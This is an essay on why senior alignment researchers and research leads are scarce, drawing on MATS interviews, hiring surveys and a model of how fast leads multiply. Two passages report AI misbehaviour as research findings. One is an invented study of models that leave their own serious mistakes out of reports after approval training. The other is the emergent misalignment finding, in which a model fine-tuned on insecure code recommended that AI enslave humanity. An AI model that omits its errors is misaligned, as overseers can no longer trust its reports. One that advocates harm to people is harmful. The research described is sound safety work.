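# The scarcity of senior alignment researchers and research leads

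## What does a research lead do?

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what the people who build and use them intend. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the product of an international conference, gives a common definition that covers an AI system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. It also gives a narrower working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still know little about what goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Day to day, alignment researchers test whether a chatbot will deceive its user, or look inside a model for the cause of a behaviour and try to train that behaviour away.

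Some people do this work on safety teams at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Arb Research's yearly survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), finds that safety teams make up under 5% of each of five large AI companies. Others do alignment research at non-profits such as FAR.AI, which has a little over 40 staff, or at universities, where professors work with their doctoral students. Some governments run AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI and study its risks; the British one is now called the AI Security Institute. Independent researchers live on grants. Many newcomers start with a fellowship, a funded programme of some months in which they do research under a mentor.

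A research lead sets a research direction, decides what to try next and is responsible for other people's work on it. FAR.AI's leads "define and own a research workstream end-to-end", according to its job advert *Research Lead*. They write a research agenda (a connected set of questions and methods that a team pursues over years), build the team, coach its junior members and still write code themselves. OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* describes a similar role, which includes setting goals and milestones for new directions and personally doing research.

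A research lead adds value mainly by choosing good projects and leading them, while a research contributor does so mainly by carrying projects out quickly. Charlie Rogers-Smith draws this distinction in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), in a passage taken almost whole from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. In experimental work, a contributor therefore needs strong programming skills and moderate research judgment, and a lead needs roughly the reverse. In theoretical work, where the output is an argument or a proof, there were hardly any contributor posts in 2022, and nearly everyone had to be a lead. A professor is a lead who also teaches and supervises students. The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses the same two categories in *AI safety technical research*. Rogers-Smith adds that leading and contributing can't be fully separated.

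### An invented project

Suppose a lead at a non-profit has two junior researchers and a worry. Companies hand AI agents jobs that take hours, and often a person reads only the report that the agent writes at the end. Developers train models partly on users' approval, and users like good news. The lead suspects that this training makes models leave their own mistakes out of their reports. (The project is made up, and so are its numbers.)

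A worry like this raises many possible research questions. One junior wants to rank every major model by honesty, but the lead rejects the idea because the ranking would be out of date within months and wouldn't explain the cause. She chooses a narrower question, whether approval training lowers the share of mistakes that a model mentions without being asked. Developers could use the answer to change their training, and she can test the question on a small model that anyone can download. The juniors read earlier papers and find a model whose developer released versions from before and after approval training. The lead won't know for a while whether she chose well. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models) at Google DeepMind, writes in the research taste part of *My Research Process* that an experiment can give results in hours or days, while feedback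 on the idea behind it can take months.

The lead keeps the first experiment small. The juniors write 200 logs of office tasks, each containing one mistake by the AI agent, such as a deleted column in a spreadsheet. Each version of the model gets the logs and writes the closing reports, and its score is the percentage of reports that mention the mistake. The lead has decided what to measure and what to compare, and she writes down in advance that she will drop the idea if the gap is under 10 percentage points. The juniors build the test, with AI agents writing most of the code. She reads the scoring code herself because experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it. This point was raised in interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 by MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for newcomers to the field.

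The first scores are 62% before approval training and 41% after, and the juniors are ready to write this up. The lead reads thirty of the reports and sees that those from the later version are about half as long. Short reports leave out more of everything, so the drop may have nothing to do with mistakes. Elsewhere in *My Research Process*, Nanda says one of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a simple, boring explanation that the researchers never tested. So the lead has the juniors hold the length of the reports constant and run the test again. The scores are now 58% before training and 49% after.

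That result is hard to read. With 200 reports from each version, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone tends to move it) is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 200 + 0.49 × 0.51 / 200) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. A gap of 9 points is less than two standard errors. If approval training made no difference at all, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in fourteen.

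Nine is also under the limit of ten that she set, so she could stop here. She could also run ten times as many reports, which would shrink the standard error to about 1.6 points and give her a precise figure for an average she may not care about. Then the junior who has read the most reports says that the later version still mentions trivial mistakes but mostly leaves out serious ones. The lead gives this two more weeks, with a new rule. The juniors will write 1,000 new logs, half with trivial mistakes and half with serious ones. If the serious ones show no clear gap, the team will publish a short negative result and move on. A stricter lead would have stopped at nine. Going on is defensible mainly because the logs are new, so the team cannot rediscover a pattern it found by searching the old ones. Even experienced researchers have no formula for this decision. Nanda had supervised more than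 20 papers when he wrote *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), and he still called the question of when to double down and when to pivot far from settled.

The fresh logs show no gap on trivial slips, but on costly mistakes the score falls from 61% before approval training to 34% after. The lead then divides the work. The junior who spotted the pattern takes over the severity experiment and will be first author. The other junior, who is faster with code, repeats the test on a second company's model. A colleague from outside the project marks 300 reports by hand to check the automatic scoring. The lead decides herself how much to claim. The team has tested only two models, on logs that people wrote by hand, so the paper makes no claim about agents at work in real companies. If a reviewer finds a fault in the scoring, the lead has to answer for it, whoever wrote the code. By the time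 the paper is out, she has picked the next question, whether a change to the training removes the effect, and the project has become the start of a research agenda.

A research project can change direction because of an unexpected result. In 2024 researchers at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, were studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. They further trained GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, said the low alignment score made the team think that the model might really be misaligned and that they should look into it. They found that the model sometimes answered harmless questions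 by recommending that AI enslave humanity, although its further training had contained only insecure code. They named the effect emergent misalignment, and other groups, including one at OpenAI, soon ran their own tests of it.

Jan Betley, who ran the experiment, describes a less planned process in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The insecure-code test came from a backlog of failed experiments and was low on his list. The experiment was about code, and he does not know why he asked the model about alignment at all. His wife and co-author, Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested checking whether the model was really misaligned. The model refused the first check, a request for a napalm recipe, and gave a clearly hostile answer only to a later, open-ended question. The final wording of that question gets such an answer about 5% of the time, so a few tries could easily have missed it. Betley thinks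 the team was very lucky, and he is probably right. But the team had also submitted a good paper to a conference by October 1 and could have published it soon afterwards. They chose instead to spend more than three months on further experiments, which led to the finding.

### Seniority, taste, management and title

People often treat four things as one when they talk about research leads, and employers' own job adverts show them coming apart.

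A senior researcher needs little supervision and can supervise others, but may never set a research direction. FAR.AI advertises a separate post, *Research Scientist*, for people who take ownership of existing agendas. An experienced scientist may bring a new agenda, but the job does not require one.

Research taste is judgment about which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. In the invented project, the lead showed taste when she turned down the honesty ranking and when she took the junior's remark seriously. The junior, who had no authority over anyone, showed some too. MATS Research describes taste as perhaps the most essential skill to cultivate and the most elusive.

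Managing people is a different job, and some employers give it to someone else. The AI Security Institute's *Research Manager* (2025) advertised for someone to coach, give feedback to and recruit for its alignment team, whose members include game theorists and complexity theorists. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, was responsible for the team's research direction. FAR.AI's *Head of Engineering (Research)* sought someone more senior, who would manage the leads of its research teams and double the technical staff from 15 to 30. About 90% of the job was management, and FAR.AI discouraged applicants who wanted to lead a research direction. Research managers in less senior posts support researchers' planning and progress without necessarily setting the direction. For example, the job in the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety* is to help fellows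 carry out projects whose aims the fellows and their mentors have set. Some other jobs close to research involve neither research taste nor line management. Much of the work in OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* is scheduling meetings, writing first drafts and following up on unfinished tasks.

Formal titles are the least reliable guide to who is a research lead, and a count based on them will include some people who aren't leads and miss others who are. FAR.AI doesn't require its research leads to have a PhD or a set number of years of experience, and it counts informal leadership as experience. The non-profit Palisade Research uses the same title, but its *Research Lead* advert describes someone with at least six years of technical experience and a record of running complex engineering projects. As of 2022, according to Rogers-Smith, Google DeepMind called leads research scientists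 and contributors research engineers, while OpenAI and Anthropic called everybody a member of technical staff.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS sorts people into three types by what they are good at. A Connector turns theory into new agendas. MATS's examples are Paul Christiano (founder of the Alignment Research Center), Buck Shlegeris (of the non-profit Redwood Research), Evan Hubinger (Anthropic) and Alex Turner (Google DeepMind). Connectors also run experiments, but they choose them based on a theory they have worked out themselves. An Iterator advances an existing agenda through fast experiments. The central example is Ethan Perez of Anthropic, and MATS also lists Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. A practised Iterator can predict how an experiment will probably turn out, and knows what to run next as soon as a machine is free. An Amplifier increases other people's output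 by managing people and projects. MATS names no individual Amplifiers, but it puts most of its own staff in this group.

MATS's types do not match the definition of a lead. The lead in the invented project did a Connector's work when she turned a worry into a question, and an Iterator's when she fixed the length of the reports and ran the test again. She was closer to an Amplifier when she gave the severity experiment to the junior who had earned it. MATS cautions that abilities converge with experience, that few people are purely one type, and that experienced researchers are often hard to sort. It classes Olah as an Iterator, while Rogers-Smith names him, alongside Christiano, as a lead who set a good new agenda. In Arb Research's list of Anthropic's safety teams, Olah heads interpretability, Perez heads control (the study of how to get safe work out of an AI system that may be misaligned)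 and Hubinger heads the team that stress-tests the company's alignment methods. The three have much the same job, but MATS classes two of them as Iterators and one as a Connector.

MATS Research reported after its 2025 interviews that labs still hire Iterators but expect AI to take over most of that work within a few years. Labs are already looking for researchers who fall between an Iterator and a Connector or, failing that, Iterators with extreme research taste.

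## What is the evidence that research leads are scarce?

People in AI safety often say that a lack of research leadership is the main thing holding the field back. In early 2024 MATS set out to check this by interviewing 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, for between half an hour and two hours each. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said in a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that they had tried to reach the most senior safety person at every organisation that was hiring. The interviewees spoke on condition of anonymity, and MATS published a blend of their views, mostly using words like "most" and "few" rather than numbers.

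MATS concluded that the claim was only partly true. It applied mainly to mid-sized organisations that wanted more leadership, and even they often valued the ability to work with people over deep ideas about the field. Most small organisations had formed around a founder's vision or had found senior advisers early, so they had plenty to work on.

| Employer | Most wanted in early 2024 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
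| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators, then Amplifiers | They had a long backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators, then machine learning engineers | The founder supplied the ideas and could still manage everybody |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then Iterators | At around 20 staff, managing people and projects became a job in itself |
| Universities | Iterators, with more interest in Connectors than elsewhere | They value work that links today's models to older AI research |
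| Independent researchers, as their funders saw it | Iterators, then Connectors | Funders preferred work on existing directions |

Some teams did not fit this pattern. In April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team called managers the most important role it was hiring for, and expected a lack of management capacity to limit its growth. But one of the MATS staff who worked on the study paraphrased the typical request across the interviews as 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

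### Hard to produce and hardly wanted

That last figure is odd, because MATS also concluded that Connectors were the hardest of the three types to develop. MATS thinks people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it, in conversation with experienced researchers who are short of time. They may produce little while they learn. Few organisations showed much interest in hiring a Connector, and according to Kidd "no one is hiring these people," although one would expect employers to compete for people who are so hard to develop.

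Interviews can understate the need for Connectors, partly because an organisation rarely needs more than one. Suppose ten non-profits each have a Connector who founded them and twenty other staff. All ten could truthfully tell an interviewer that they have no opening for another Connector. An eleventh could still be very valuable, because she could start another non-profit and create twenty jobs. The interviews would miss this because they cover only existing organisations. When MATS's results came out, a reader similarly objected that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about the need for founders.

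Kidd's own explanation is that anyone who is good at creating research agendas is already well known and has a job, often leading an organisation they founded. Employers have little reason to advertise for these people because they won't apply.

The people who do apply are mostly unproven, and employers find it hard to tell which of them will turn out well. MATS's interviewees mostly agreed that reliably spotting a strong Connector required several experts to talk with the person at length, usually over weeks. An inexperienced Connector contributes little in the meantime, whereas an inexperienced Iterator can run useful experiments almost at once and can be judged fairly well from a CV or a timed coding test. When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, they said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of "idea guys" have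 poor ones. Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas.

Even a proven Connector may be of little use to leaders who disagree with their ideas, however much the rest of the field admires that person. Some growing organisations looked for an Amplifier who also had strong research taste, but found that people with a strong vision tended to be worse at compromise. They hired for the ability to compromise and left the vision to their existing leaders.

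So good Connectors could be rare even if hardly anyone advertises for one. MATS saw many aspiring Connectors among its applicants, and suspected that the field was attracting too many beginners who weren't ready to refine their ideas or lead anyone. The 2024 interviews can't show whether the field needs more good Connectors. If another strong Connector would found another strong organisation, there is a shortage that no employer reports, but the field can grow for some time without many new Connectors if the existing agendas are sound and only need more people to work on them.

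Kidd leans towards the latter view. He likes a broad portfolio of research bets and thinks more ideas would be good, but he believes the central ones are still the best available. He would advise a strong Iterator against dropping them to look for a new paradigm. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, cited a survey by the company AE Studio in which alignment researchers tended to think the field did not yet have all the ideas it needed. Kidd doubted that the survey represented the field, though he allowed that it might.

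### The 2025 interviews

John Teichman conducted and analysed all 23 interviews that MATS ran in the last quarter of 2025, and he wrote the report. He spoke to people at funders, think tanks, labs, non-profits, companies and government bodies. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. It described the result as a synthesis of interview impressions and did not claim to measure anything. Fewer interviews covered policy and governance than technical work, so the conclusions about technical work rest on more evidence.

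This time the main finding was a shortage of senior people. Technical organisations told Teichman that they had too few people who could supervise and mentor others. A senior researcher can look after only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, and money does not change that. Organisations therefore hired people who needed very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who could set an agenda and contribute straight away. They also had to avoid bad hires, because a struggling newcomer would take up scarce mentoring time. They relied most on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate.

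If this account is right, the shortage partly maintains itself. Organisations that lack supervisors do not take on juniors, who then miss the experience that might have turned them into supervisors. Teichman did find exceptions at some larger organisations, where supervisors had time to spare but the organisations could not hire because of internal headcount rules.

The two rounds do not clearly show that the field moved from mostly wanting people to carry out research in 2024 to mostly wanting people to supervise it. The second round had a different interviewer and a wider range of organisations, and MATS never formally checked how well its 2024 results had held up. There was also still demand for Iterators.

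A majority of the technical organisations had come to expect that Connectors would be more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine work of running experiments. A Connector's ideas used to be worth little without a team to test them, and the team was the expensive part. If AI agents can run the tests, one person with a good idea can get much further alone, and the supply of ideas worth testing becomes the limit on progress. MATS looked beyond its interviewees' current hiring and suggested that, for the field as a whole, producing people who set agendas may be worth more than producing people who work on existing ones.

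Kidd made a different forecast a few weeks later. He expected Amplifiers to be the most sought-after type within a year or two, because coding agents would lower the technical skill that research requires and leave people management as the bottleneck. The two forecasts depend on whether AI agents help labs employ more junior researchers, who would need managers, or replace them, which would leave fewer people to manage and make choosing the research direction matter more. Neither forecast has much of a track record to support it, and MATS's interviewees disagreed with one another about future needs in 2024.

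### One manager with 18 reports

Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, while FAR.AI and MATS were doubling. Some people at OpenAI managed 10 to 20 others, he said, and he believed that one person on the Anthropic team had 18 direct reports. An organisation in that position has to judge whether a new hire is good enough to justify the extra load on a manager, and whether they could soon manage others. Kidd called this the limiting constraint. Hiring managers told MATS that they had the money and a clear need, but that candidates fell short of the bar.

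Some made-up numbers show how quickly fast growth leads to this. Suppose a team of 24 has three leads who supervise seven people each, and it triples to 72 in a year. With the same three leads, each would supervise 23 people. To keep the groups at seven, the team needs nine leads, so it has to find six more within the year. If it promotes all six from its original 21 juniors, two in every seven must be ready to lead after about a year. If it finds only some of the six, a manager can end up with 18 reports. Talking with each of them for an hour a week and spending another hour reading their results would take that manager 36 hours a week, before any research of their own.

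The MATS staff member who paraphrased the typical request in 2024 also estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators and is responsible for about half of what they produce, which makes the manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees. The estimate came without data and holds only if the organisation could not have hired those Iterators otherwise. The same person pointed out that many organisations promote managers from staff who have been there for over a year, so they need fewer from outside than the ratio suggests.

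A manager having many direct reports is also ambiguous evidence. Kidd described these labs as very flat, and a flat structure can be a choice. Eighteen reports would be a sign of plentiful senior talent if they set their own research directions and their manager only handled leave and pay, but a sign of scarcity if they were beginners under one lead. Kidd did not say which case the Anthropic team was closer to, and he was recalling the figure from outside the company.

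Kidd also estimated that the AI safety field was growing by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70%. In three years, the field would roughly double at that rate, while applications would more than triple at 50%, which is near the middle of his range. This is consistent with the field being unable to absorb its newcomers, though Kidd only guessed at the cause, mentioning a high hiring bar and perhaps too few founders.

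### Managers may be scarcer than leads

Organisations can relieve research leads by giving part of their job to research managers, but research managers also seem to be hard to find. They can keep projects on schedule and notice when someone is stuck, though they cannot tell a team that it is asking the wrong question. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* describes research management as a substantial bottleneck. The job requires some familiarity with the research, management experience and skill with people, and many of those who would suit it want to be researchers themselves. But a research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and 80,000 Hours thinks that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job very well. If so, this part of the supervision problem is easier to solve than a shortage of research leads would be.

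The article draws on a conversation with Kidd, so it is less independent than it looks, although 80,000 Hours adds that other leaders were telling it similar things. A 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours also reports that organisations in two talent surveys, one its own and one by a grantmaker, struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts: chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior programme or people managers. One expert found good programme managers much harder to hire than researchers because fewer people wanted the job.

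The best evidence against a special shortage of research leads is an earlier survey, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), in which 38 people who ran organisations working on AI risk described their hiring needs. The hardest candidates to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew the field. Research leads were not on the list. However, the organisations were of many kinds, so an overall ranking could easily have left out a shortage that affected only technical teams.

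The training organisation BlueDot got a result closer to MATS's when it talked to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that their main difficulty was finding people who cared deeply about AI risk and could own and lead work independently. BlueDot combined their descriptions of the research lead they wanted into a profile of a recognised expert who has taken high-quality research from first question to publication and whose questions open up new directions. But the managers wanted the same independence from engineers, policy staff and communications staff, so they described a general lack of experienced people, including research leads.

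### Who did the asking

Much of this evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the answer. MATS trains researchers and depends on donors who believe the field needs more researchers. BlueDot's article ends by recommending BlueDot's free course. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that the field gives too little status to founders and to people who build programmes for newcomers, and that this limits its growth. He declared a conflict of interest, since he is both, and described the piece as "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he would like.

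MATS has a stake in the answer, but its 2025 finding that employers couldn't absorb more juniors is more believable because it is awkward for an organisation that trains juniors. Its proposed remedies deserve a little more suspicion. One was for fellows to leave their programmes with a standard evaluation from their mentor, which a fellowship like MATS is well placed to supply.

Anonymity probably made the interviewees franker about colleagues and hiring, but nobody outside MATS can ask them what they meant. It also hides how much the sources overlap. The field is small, and the same hiring manager may have spoken to MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours, in which case three reports would contain one person's opinion. Relying on employers is also a problem because almost all of them would like more experienced people who need no training, and they lose nothing by saying so. An employer that offers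 too little money or mistakenly rejects good candidates will also report a shortage.

Job adverts are evidence that does not depend on what employers tell interviewers, but the two available counts seem to disagree. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) sorts the AI-related jobs on the charity's board in 2023 and 2024 by experience. Most were for people with one to four or five to nine years of experience, and fewer were for senior staff. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers the 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations had open on 17 June 2026. About 46% had a senior title, such as director or head of a department, and only 6% were open to people early in their careers.

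The two counts used different organisations and different definitions of seniority, so the gap between them is weak evidence of change over time. Both probably miss many senior jobs, because 80,000 Hours often heard from employers who would love to hire people with decades of experience but may never have advertised for them. Both also include non-research jobs, and the snapshot counts a chief of staff as senior just as it would a principal scientist. Neither count includes how long a post had been open or how many suitable people had turned it down. A research lead's post that stayed empty for a year at a competitive salary would be much stronger evidence of scarcity than any of these percentages.

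## How long does it take to become a research lead?

A field can be short of research leads simply because most of its members arrived recently. Suppose that a field grows by a share g every year and that nobody leaves. The share of its members with at least T years in the field is then

(1 + g)^(−T).

In a field growing 10% a year, 62% of members have at least five years of experience, compared with only 13% in a field growing 50% a year. The newcomers may be brilliant and well trained, but they haven't had time to gain that experience.

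*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by Stephen McAleese, gives the most detailed headcount for AI safety. He found 70 organisations that had done technical AI safety work, estimated the full-time staff of each, and fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025. His estimates were about 600 technical staff in 2025 and growth of 21% a year. At that rate, about 39% of them (1.21^(−5) ≈ 0.39), or 230 people, would have at least five years in the field.

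That share is probably too high. The 21% describes a 15-year curve, and the field has grown faster in recent years. The 16 organisations in McAleese's table that existed in 2020 account for 154 staff. The active total in 2025 was 604, so the field was about a quarter of that size five years earlier, implying growth of 31% a year. Even 154 is likely an overestimate, because McAleese gave each organisation the same headcount for every year it existed. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety staff in both 2010 and 2025. McAleese noted in a comment that this makes his figures for the early years higher than those in his previous model. The previous model had growth at 28% a year, according to the thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*.

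People also leave. If 5% left each year, regardless of experience, and total growth stayed the same, the 39% would fall to 30% and the quarter to about a fifth.

Other objections concern whom the table counts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, told McAleese that the table covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It misses academics who do the same work under another name, as well as many Chinese groups. The researcher also put the Center's technical staff at about 18, while the table lists 10. These gaps make the field look smaller than it is, but they change the share of experienced people only if the missing people have been in the field for more or less time than the rest. Some of the academics probably have been in it longer. Another reader thought that growth was starting to slow in 2025. McAleese replied that he had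 collected the data in September, before all of that year's new organisations had appeared. If growth does slow, the share of experienced people will rise even if training does not improve.

Counting papers gives a much lower estimate of the share of the field with five years' experience than counting people does. *Whose Safety?* (Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, 2026), a study of how safety research neglects harm to Black people, used language models to sort the 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. It found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. If papers stand in for people, only about 3% of the field (34/1,282) has five years' experience.

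Papers are a poor stand-in for researchers, however. The number of safety papers rose 38-fold partly because the conferences nearly tripled in size, while safety's share of accepted papers rose 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. One person can also write several papers a year, and conferences miss work that appears only online. The definition of safety research matters most. Silva and Oduro counted only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put work on the reliability of narrower models in another class. Someone who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and on chatbots in 2025 would count as a newcomer, despite having five years of closely related experience. The true share of researchers with five years in the field is therefore well above 3%, and a quarter is a more believable guess than either extreme.

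### How fast leads can multiply

Five years in a field doesn't make someone a research lead. Growth has a further effect here because current leads train future ones. To model this, suppose the number of leads grows at a steady rate r. Each lead takes on m new mentees a year, a share p of whom become leads after T years, and a share d of leads leaves each year.

The people who become leads this year started as mentees T years ago. There were fewer leads then to take them on, by a factor of e^(−rT). For every lead in the field today, p × m × e^(−rT) new ones therefore arrive in a year, and d leave. Growth is arrivals minus departures, so

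r + d = p × m × e^(−rT).

Let m = 4, p = 0.1, d = 0.05 and T = 5. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Because r is on both sides of the equation, it is simplest to solve it by trying values. At r = 0.144 the left side is 0.194 and the right side is 0.4 × e^(−0.72), or 0.195, so the number of leads grows by about 14% a year.

| Change to the starting assumptions | Yearly growth in leads (r) |
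|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Leads take 3 years to develop (T = 3) | 18% |
| Leads take 2.5 years to develop (T = 2.5) | 20% |
| A fifth of mentees become leads (p = 0.2) | 22% |
| T = 3 and p = 0.2 together | 29% |
| A tenth of leads leave each year (d = 0.1) | 12% |
| Leads take 15 years to develop (T = 15) | 8% |

The model compounds growth continuously, so McAleese's 21% a year becomes a rate of 19%. Under the starting assumptions, the number of leads grows more slowly than that, and after ten years each lead would have about 60% more people to supervise. To keep up, the field would have to turn 16% of mentees into leads, or nearly a third if it grows by 31% a year.

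Doubling the share of mentees who become leads raises the field's growth rate slightly more than halving the time they need. Each change also has a larger effect when combined with the other. Cutting this time from five years to three adds four points to the growth rate when a tenth of mentees become leads and seven points when a fifth do, because delay reduces growth more in a field that is growing faster.

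Leads could also take on more mentees. The equation contains only the product of m and p, so doubling m also produces 22% if each mentee remains as likely to succeed. If doubling the number of mentees halves each one's chance of success, the field gains nothing. The employers who told MATS in 2025 that a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors were in effect worried about this.

The assumption of four mentees roughly matches practice. According to MATS's profile *Marius Hobbhahn*, the programme's winter 2022–23 cohort had 58 scholars and 17 mentors, or 3.4 scholars per mentor. Some people take on far more. Neel Nanda has mentored about 50 people in four years, or about 12 a year. The value of p is much harder to estimate, partly because a newcomer may have two or three mentors before getting a job and would then count as two or three mentees.

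The model leaves out leads who come from other fields and people who teach themselves. It also treats T and p as independent, though an organisation that promotes people after three years instead of five will probably promote some who aren't ready. The equation would count them as leads even though they would lead badly.

### Four quick careers

The best-known young leads took less than the model's five years. Nanda was 26 and had only an undergraduate degree when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in July 2025. He had been in interpretability for about four years and was running Google DeepMind's team in that area. He had joined as an individual researcher and gradually took over after the team's lead stepped down a few months later. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, says he had no management experience.

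Nanda puts most of this down to luck. Interpretability was exciting but tiny when he entered it, and he says that in a fast-growing field a person can become one of the most experienced very quickly, "in ways that are not actually that related to how good you are." In a field growing 31% a year, a person with four years of experience has been there longer than two-thirds of its members, compared with less than a fifth at 5% growth.

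Marius Hobbhahn became a lead by co-founding an organisation. He did a PhD in Bayesian machine learning from 2020 to 2023, according to Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. His CV lists a part-time fellowship at Epoch, which forecasts AI progress, from June 2022 to April 2023, and he was a MATS scholar that winter. In May 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their users and developers, and became its chief executive. *Can we make AI safe?*, a profile in the British magazine Prospect, described him at 27 as one of the field's leaders. He also leads Apollo's evaluations team and is now a MATS mentor.

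Jesse Hoogland had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-technology start-up before he joined the same MATS cohort (*Announcing Timaeus*, 2023). In June 2023, a few months after that winter's programme, he and his colleagues began planning Timaeus, a non-profit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to study how AI systems develop during training. By November they were running a conference in Oxford on this research agenda. Hoogland became executive director and now leads several of Timaeus's projects.

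He had help from someone much more established, however. Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, gave up a tenured academic post to apply singular learning theory to alignment. Hoogland has since announced a new organisation, with Murfet and Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute also on the founding team. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. A young founder can supply the energy and organising skill while an older colleague supplies much of the research judgment, and their job titles won't show this division of work.

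Lisa Thiergart was in the same cohort, under Alex Turner. *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud* reports that she later became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. By January 2026 she was a senior director at the SL5 task force, which works on AI security. Alex Cloud went from Turner's mentee to his co-mentor in a single round of the programme.

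How long these people took depends on the starting point. Hobbhahn founded Apollo three years after he began his PhD, eleven months after he joined Epoch and months after he entered MATS. If the PhD taught him to choose problems and judge results, three years is the relevant figure, and T in the model should include time that future leads spend in other fields. Hoogland's earlier start-up may have taught him how to run an organisation. Nanda had no similar management experience, but he did a lot of research during his four years in interpretability.

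The four jobs also differ in what they demand. Running an existing team at a large company, founding an evaluations company, building a non-profit around a mathematical theory and holding a research lead's post at an established institute all involve answering for other people's research, but only some require inventing an agenda. Nanda thinks PhDs are often better than company jobs for learning to do that, because a student can follow an odd idea without anyone really being able to stop them. He also jokes that skipping a PhD saved him five years, and he persuaded a strong PhD student to leave early and join his team. People who take the fastest route to leading a team may therefore take longer to lead a new line of work.

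### Age and discovery in older sciences

These careers are very short by the standards of biomedicine. A biomedical researcher in the United States usually becomes fully independent with a first R01, the standard large grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or an equivalent award. NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) puts the median age at about 42 for every year from 2021 to 2025, and at 41 for those with a PhD and no medical degree. The average age at which PhDs received their first such grant rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004, according to *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*.

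If biomedical PhDs start as mentees at around 26, they take about 15 years to become leads at 41. With T = 15 in the model, the number of leads grows by only 8% a year. That is too slow to supply enough of them for a field that doubles every few years.

However, the age at first R01 partly reflects how long people wait for money. NIH's DP5 award, for researchers at the start of their careers, had 12 recipients in 2025, with a median age of 34. They were presumably exceptional, but their awards show that some researchers are ready to lead research well before the usual age. Budget rules also affect how many researchers get a first grant, regardless of their ability. The number of first-time recipients of R01-type grants fell from 2,254 in 2024 to 1,735 in 2025, partly because NIH began to pay for more projects in full at the outset.

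The economist Benjamin Jones attributes late starts to the "burden of knowledge", meaning that each generation of researchers has to learn more than the last before it can add anything. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2005) found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did the work that made them famous rose by about six years over the 20th century. Only 7% had done that work by the age of 26.

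An ageing population could produce such a trend by itself, since a country with more 50-year-olds will have more 50-year-old inventors. Jones therefore compared his innovators with athletes, and found no upward trend in the ages at which baseball players won most-valuable-player awards or runners broke world records. He then used a statistical model to separate the age mix of the American population from people's productivity at each age. He estimated that great innovators began producing major ideas at about age 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. They did not make up for the later start by producing more in later life, so their potential lifetime output fell by about 30%.

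Jones shows that an increase in the value of education does not necessarily make people study for longer. A researcher deciding whether to study for another year weighs the improvement in all her later work against the year of work she would give up at her present standard. If education makes everyone 50% more productive at every stage, both rise by half, so she stops studying at the same age as before. Growth in the basic knowledge that a researcher must acquire can explain why researchers start later, because it makes an early start less productive relative to a later one. Longer doctorates explained only about half of the delay that Jones found, and he suggests that training after the PhD may explain some of the rest.

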